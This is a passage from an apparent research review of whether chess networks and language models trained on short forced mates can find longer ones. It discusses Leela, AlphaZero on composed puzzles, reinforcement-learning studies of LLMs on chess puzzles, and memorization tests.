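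If longer wins begin with sacrifices more often, accuracy could fall with depth because later layers override correct moves from earlier ones, even if look-ahead does not get worse. An experimenter could test this by recording, for each mate length, how often the complete network is right and how often any earlier layer is. Because an earlier layer can be right by chance, the second figure needs a baseline, such as how often some layer prefers a plausible but losing move.

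### Unfamiliar positions and deep ones

A position can be hard for a network because the win is long or because the network has seen little like it. One of Cruz's experiments separates these causes unusually well, because its positions are shallow but rare. The Lichess database contains no suitable puzzles where two different first moves both force mate in two, so Cruz built some by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither mate. Its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so it may have rated a slower win just as highly. But when Cruz altered one position to discourage the alternative rook moves, Leela did prefer the mates.

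By contrast, the tablebase tests described earlier suggest that Leela handles many long wins in familiar kinds of positions well, even without search.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested whether their network could find whole solutions to puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces. It solved 54.7% of these, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Length doesn't explain the lower score, because the unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.36 moves against 3.69. But the 4.1-point difference is slightly smaller than its margin of error, which is about 4.3 points with 1,000 puzzles in each set.

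The drop was much larger on positions from ordinary games. The network matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of familiar positions, but only 30.5% of positions where one side had more pieces of some type than it starts with. This could be because the positions were unfamiliar or because they offered many good moves. In starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled, the network's move was Stockfish's first choice only 22.7% of the time and among its top ten 88.8% of the time. These starting positions have no known forced win, so they don't test depth.

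Composed puzzles, which people invent rather than take from games, are often both unfamiliar and deep. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on two sets of puzzles collected or composed to trick chess programs. The Challenge set contains puzzles with several steps. The Penrose set consists largely of positions where one side has far more material but can't make progress, so it tests whether a program recognizes a draw and barely tests whether it can find a long win. Even with a million search simulations per position, a version of AlphaZero solved only 11.76% of the Challenge set and 3.64% of the Penrose set.

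Zahavy and colleagues then retrained AlphaZero, letting it start some of its training games from the puzzle positions but never showing it the solutions. It now solved 76.47% of the Challenge set and 96.23% of the Penrose set. The Challenge percentages match 2 and 13 out of 17, although the paper describes 15 puzzles, and either way the set is tiny. In another test, AlphaZero trained on part of the Penrose set and solved 88.24% of the rest. After training on just one Penrose position, it solved only 11.76% of a test based on a different one.

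Zahavy and colleagues attribute the original failures to unfamiliar positions and to AlphaZero rarely trying the right moves during practice. Unfamiliarity convincingly explains the failures on the Penrose set. The Challenge result is harder to interpret, because practising from a puzzle both makes the position familiar and gives the program many attempts at its long solution. Adding starting positions from partway through the solutions, which leave less of the win to find, raised the score from 76.47% to 88.23%. More varied move choices during practice raised it to 94.11%. Length therefore probably contributed to some of the failures.

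Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, found that Stockfish did better than Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed endgame from the 1970s. The two programs differ in their networks and their search methods, so a comparison on one position can't show whether Leela struggled because the win was long or because the position was unusual.

Testing a network at every step of a composed solution would help to separate the effect of depth from that of unfamiliar positions. The position changes only gradually during the solution, so it should stay about equally unfamiliar while the remaining win gets shorter. If the network fails at the start but plays correctly from some later point, depth is the more likely obstacle. If it still fails two moves from mate, the problem is probably the unfamiliar position.

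## Language models trained on chess puzzles

The networks in the last section choose a move in a single pass. A language model can first write out lines of play, which gives it more steps before it chooses, so training on short tactics might teach it a procedure that also works on longer ones. A search of research papers found no study that trained a language model on mates in one or two and tested it on longer mates. The training studies from 2025 and 2026 mix puzzle lengths, and most of their models still fail on many short tactics.

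### Written reasoning as extra steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs through its layers once, from first to last. Information from earlier tokens can enter along the way, but it only moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model with 30 layers that writes 100 tokens before answering can therefore carry a result through up to 3,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on fixed-depth transformers covers a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that can write more as problems get longer.

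Looping a block of layers also adds steps, but the looped chess networks described earlier pass on 32,768 numbers after each iteration and overwrite the old ones. A written token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, but it stays in view for the rest of the answer, as does the original position. A language model can therefore write down one line of play, go back to the start and try another. Training can trace an error back through every iteration of a looped network, but not through a written token, because choosing a token is all-or-nothing. Researchers therefore either give the language model written examples to imitate or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the finished answer.

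Written reasoning can't cover every line of play, since even a mate in two can involve 27,000 lines. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated an average of 12,193 tokens per puzzle, less than half a token for each of 27,000 lines. Their own model, C1-4B, generated 178. Both models must skip most moves, so they depend on predicting well which ones matter.

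Extra reasoning steps don't necessarily lead to better moves. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) compares written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model keeps intermediate results in its activations, much as a looped network does. In the July 2026 results, the model made legal moves 38% of the time with imitation alone, 52% with written reasoning and reinforcement learning, and 61% with latent reasoning and reinforcement learning. But it matched Stockfish's first choice only 9% to 10% of the time at every stage.

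### Learning from rewards

Most of the puzzle studies use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same puzzle several times, and a program gives answer i a reward r_i. Training then makes that answer more or less likely according to

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The model learns nothing from a puzzle if every answer in the group earns the same reward. Suppose only the correct move earns a reward and the group has eight answers. A model that solves a puzzle 30% of the time has a 94% chance of getting it right at least once, but a model that solves it 1% of the time has only an 8% chance. With this reward, the model therefore learns mostly from puzzles it can already sometimes solve, even if the data includes much longer ones.

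Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tried both a right-or-wrong reward and a graded one. The graded reward was the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by the 270-million-parameter chess transformer from Ruoss and colleagues. Two of the three base models failed to learn with the right-or-wrong reward. The graded reward usually did better, but every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles. Hwang and colleagues compare this with 66.5% for a chess model rated 1,800.

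*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing rewards with verbalized action masking, which gives the model a list of allowed moves. If none of the model's eight answers is the best move, the program removes the moves already tried and asks again, for up to four rounds. On unseen puzzles, a model with 3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed one with 7 billion trained by ordinary GRPO.

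C1-4B started from a base model that solved almost none of the test puzzles, so Tang and colleagues first trained it to imitate written solutions. Stockfish supplied the correct line for each puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation as if it had found the line itself. After this training, C1-4B solved 40.9% of the test puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised that to 48.1%, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

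| Study | Base models | Training data | Reward | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, July 2025 | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 19,200 positions from puzzles | Chance of winning, or exact match | 25% to 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | 100,000 positions, or games against an engine | Stockfish's expected score | Shown only in graphs |
| Tang and colleagues, March 2026 | Qwen3 4B | 39,609 written solutions, then 39,585 new puzzles | Exact match | 48.1% |

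The accuracies come from different test sets, so the gap between 30% and 48.1% doesn't measure how much better one method is. *ChessArena* (2025) also describes training two 8-billion-parameter models by imitation and then GRPO, but its imitation data consists of chess discussions and games played on its own platform.

### Whether the written reasoning finds the move

Hwang and colleagues suspected that their models knew too little chess for reinforcement learning to build on. They gave the untrained base models a position and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0.0%. The test is strict because the standard notation also records castling rights and move counts, and an error in either presumably counts as a failure. But a model that can't track the board for a few moves can't gain much from writing out a longer line.

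Before reinforcement learning, they also trained two of the models on 1,000 written solutions from OpenAI's o3. The models then wrote much fuller explanations, but their accuracy levelled off at about the same point, and Llama's fell. C1-4B improved far more from imitation, perhaps because it had about 40 times as many examples. Tang and colleagues found that its accuracy after imitation alone rose from 20.1% with 8,000 examples to 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000. The extra examples may have improved the model's reasoning or only taught it more patterns.

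*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compares copies of Qwen2.5 7B trained on different kinds of chess data before reinforcement learning. One kind gave only the best move, and another gave the best line for the next four to six plies. Both led to similar final performance, but models trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that contradicted the move they chose. This suggests that much of the skill can lie outside the written text, since the contradictions should have hurt their performance a lot if the models had relied on that text to calculate.

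Dionisopoulos and colleagues also wrote out a search in words, including the branches it rejected, and trained a model to imitate it. Of their datasets, this one comes closest to teaching a repeatable look-ahead procedure, but training on it made performance worse. They attribute the decline to the large amount of routine wording around each useful move. A more compact record of the same search might work better, so the result isn't strong evidence that language models can't learn to search.

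### Lengths in training and test

C1-4B found the first move in 16 of 25 mates in one (64%) and 14 of 25 mates in two (56%), a difference of two puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 56% and 40%.

These results can't show extrapolation to longer mates, because the training puzzles included longer mates than the test. Tang and colleagues trained on mates in one to five, and they deliberately included more of the rarer themes, so each of the two training sets contained more than 800 mates in five. Their test follows the protocol of Wen and colleagues, which limits solution length and so excludes any mate longer than three moves.

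Hwang and colleagues split each puzzle's solution into separate positions and trained on all of them, so a mate in three also supplies a mate in two and a mate in one. Their main results give one accuracy per model and don't separate short puzzles from long ones. Zhang and colleagues tested on the 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues and scored only one move per puzzle. They also report one accuracy per model. Forcing a model to try neglected moves might help it find quiet first moves in long wins, but their results don't show whether it did.

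C1-4B's scores by puzzle rating give some indirect evidence. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65%, but its accuracy on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. With 100 puzzles at each level, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the gains on easy puzzles carried over to the hardest ones. When Tang and colleagues used only hard puzzles for reinforcement learning, overall accuracy rose by 1.1 points, compared with 7.2 for their balanced mixture. They attribute the smaller gain to unreliable written explanations on hard puzzles. The scarcity of correct answers to reward probably also contributed.

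### Tests of memorization

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, first released in January 2026, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker tested general language models on 500 positions at each of three distances from their likely training data. The familiar positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate ones come from playing 20 random plies from the starting position and are absent from that database. A program made the unfamiliar ones by putting the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

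The table shows GPT-5's results from September and October 2025. Loss is the average amount by which a move worsened Stockfish's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

| Positions | Illegal moves, minimal reasoning | Illegal moves, moderate reasoning | Loss, minimal | Loss, moderate | Tokens, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3.0% | 0% | 56 | 9 | 3,426 |
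| Intermediate | 21.0% | 0% | 441 | 70 | 11,800 |
| Unfamiliar | 65.0% | 12.4% | 838 | 287 | 16,953 |

Pleiss and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. They divide the percentage improvement by the number of tokens, and find that 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions but only 3.8% in unfamiliar ones. Much of this difference comes from the measure itself. An improvement can't exceed 100%, and the model used about 17,000 tokens per unfamiliar position, so even perfect play there would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most in the unfamiliar positions.

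The illegal moves are better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But part of the increase has a simpler cause, which is that the player to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. These checks account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, depending on the GPT model. When the player isn't in check, illegal moves still become more common from intermediate to unfamiliar positions, but by less.

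Pleiss and colleagues did not vary depth separately or select positions for having a forced win. They acknowledge that the three groups also differ in material and tactical character. Their results concern strange-looking positions, which can occur in both short and long mates.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (May 2026) describes KinGPT, the small puzzle-trained model mentioned earlier. Ethan Tang, who did not work on C1-4B, trained it to give the best move with no written reasoning. Its main training set had 13.3 million positions from Lichess puzzles, none identical to a test position. The best version, which also trained on some positions from engine games, found the right first move in about 70% of puzzles across 20 themes. C1-4B had scored 53.6% on a different sample with the same themes.

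KinGPT found the first move in about 87% of mates in one and 85% of mates in two. (The published table gives slightly lower figures because it shows the midpoints of confidence intervals.) A model can therefore do well on such tests without writing out any look-ahead. But KinGPT was trained on about 170 times as many positions as C1-4B had training puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how C1-4B finds its moves. It also doesn't show that KinGPT only matches patterns, since the experiments on Leela found signs of look-ahead within a single pass.

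Another version of KinGPT was trained only on 54,681 positions from engine games and found 2.2% of the correct moves in mates in one to three. Games may be poor training data for tactics, but this version also had less than 1/200 as many positions. Neither comparison separates training and test puzzles by depth.

KinGPT found about 85% of the moves in mates in one to three and solved 75% of the puzzles, but these pooled figures don't show how its accuracy changes with depth. If errors were independent, a model with 85% accuracy at every depth would solve about 73% of the puzzles, and so would a model with 95% accuracy one move from mate, 80% at two moves and 65% at three.

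### Scores by mate length

In March 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that GPT-5 found the first move in 96% of mates in one and 96% of mates in two. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 84% on both. Puzzle rating made a far bigger difference. GPT-5 fell from 95% on beginner puzzles to 31% on expert ones, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88% to 44%. One extra move evidently adds little difficulty for these models, but the test didn't include mates long enough to show the effect of five or six extra moves.

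*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, October 2026) tested 12 language models on 119 composed Chinese chess positions in which the side to move can force mate. A model succeeded only if it won the game against a strong engine. In the main setting, the models saw the updated board and a list of legal moves at every turn. The last column below gives the rough accuracy per move that would produce each win rate if every move had to be right and errors were independent.

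| Forced mate | Winner's moves | Average win rate | Implied accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 plies | 3 | 11.1% | 48% |
| 7 plies | 4 | 6.1% | 50% |
| 9 plies | 5 | 2.9% | 49% |
| 11 plies | 6 | 1.8% | 51% |

The win rate falls by more than four fifths, but the implied accuracy per move hardly changes, so the decline could come entirely from the models having more chances to make a mistake. This estimate of accuracy is rough because the models can sometimes recover from a slower move. Averaging strong and weak models can also hide a modest decline in accuracy per move, and three of the 12 models account for three quarters of the wins. First-move accuracy at each length would be more informative, but the main results combine the lengths.

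Chai and colleagues also show that a correct first move is weak evidence that a model has calculated the whole win. The models chose the engine's preferred first move in 26.1% of games, compared with 3.3% for random legal moves, but won only 13.9% of those games. The remaining win is shorter after the right first move, so a model that had worked out the whole line should usually have been able to finish it. Many of the correct first moves probably came from partial calculation or from cues such as a promising check.

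The models could also test lines of up to eight plies on a copy of the board, supplying both sides' moves themselves. Of these lines, 32.3% stopped at an illegal move. When a line could be compared with the game, the defender's actual reply differed from the one in the model's line 49.3% of the time. Two defences may be equally good, so a different reply isn't always a mistake in the model's analysis, but a forced win needs an answer to both defences.

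Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest win rate, 22.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 9.0%. Gemini won 46 of the 119 positions at least once in three attempts, but only seven in all three. Developers have released newer models since, so these scores don't show the limit of what language models can now do.

### The nearest result to a depth split

The December 2023 easy-to-hard experiment by Burns and colleagues is still the closest to training on short forced wins and testing on longer ones. In it, training on low-rated puzzles didn't help with the hardest ones. For each model size, the experiment also included copies trained on hard puzzles and on puzzles of all ratings, a comparison that the recurrent-network studies lack. But it split the puzzles by rating rather than by the length of the forced win, and its models had already seen chess games in pretraining.

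*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) controls earlier training more tightly. Its chess model trained first on one million Lichess games that don't overlap with the benchmark's puzzles, then on the puzzles' next moves. The paper too studies generalization by difficulty rather than mate length. Ordinary games like these also contain wins of every length.

Researchers could run the missing test with few changes to the method behind C1-4B. They could limit both training stages to mates in one and two, then test on mates in three, four and five. They should also vary the 512-token limit on each answer during reinforcement learning. If the model uses writing to look ahead, a tighter limit should hurt it most on the longest mates. Mates of different lengths would need to look equally familiar, because GPT-5 wrote five times as much in strange positions as in ordinary openings, even though those positions weren't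 chosen by length of win.
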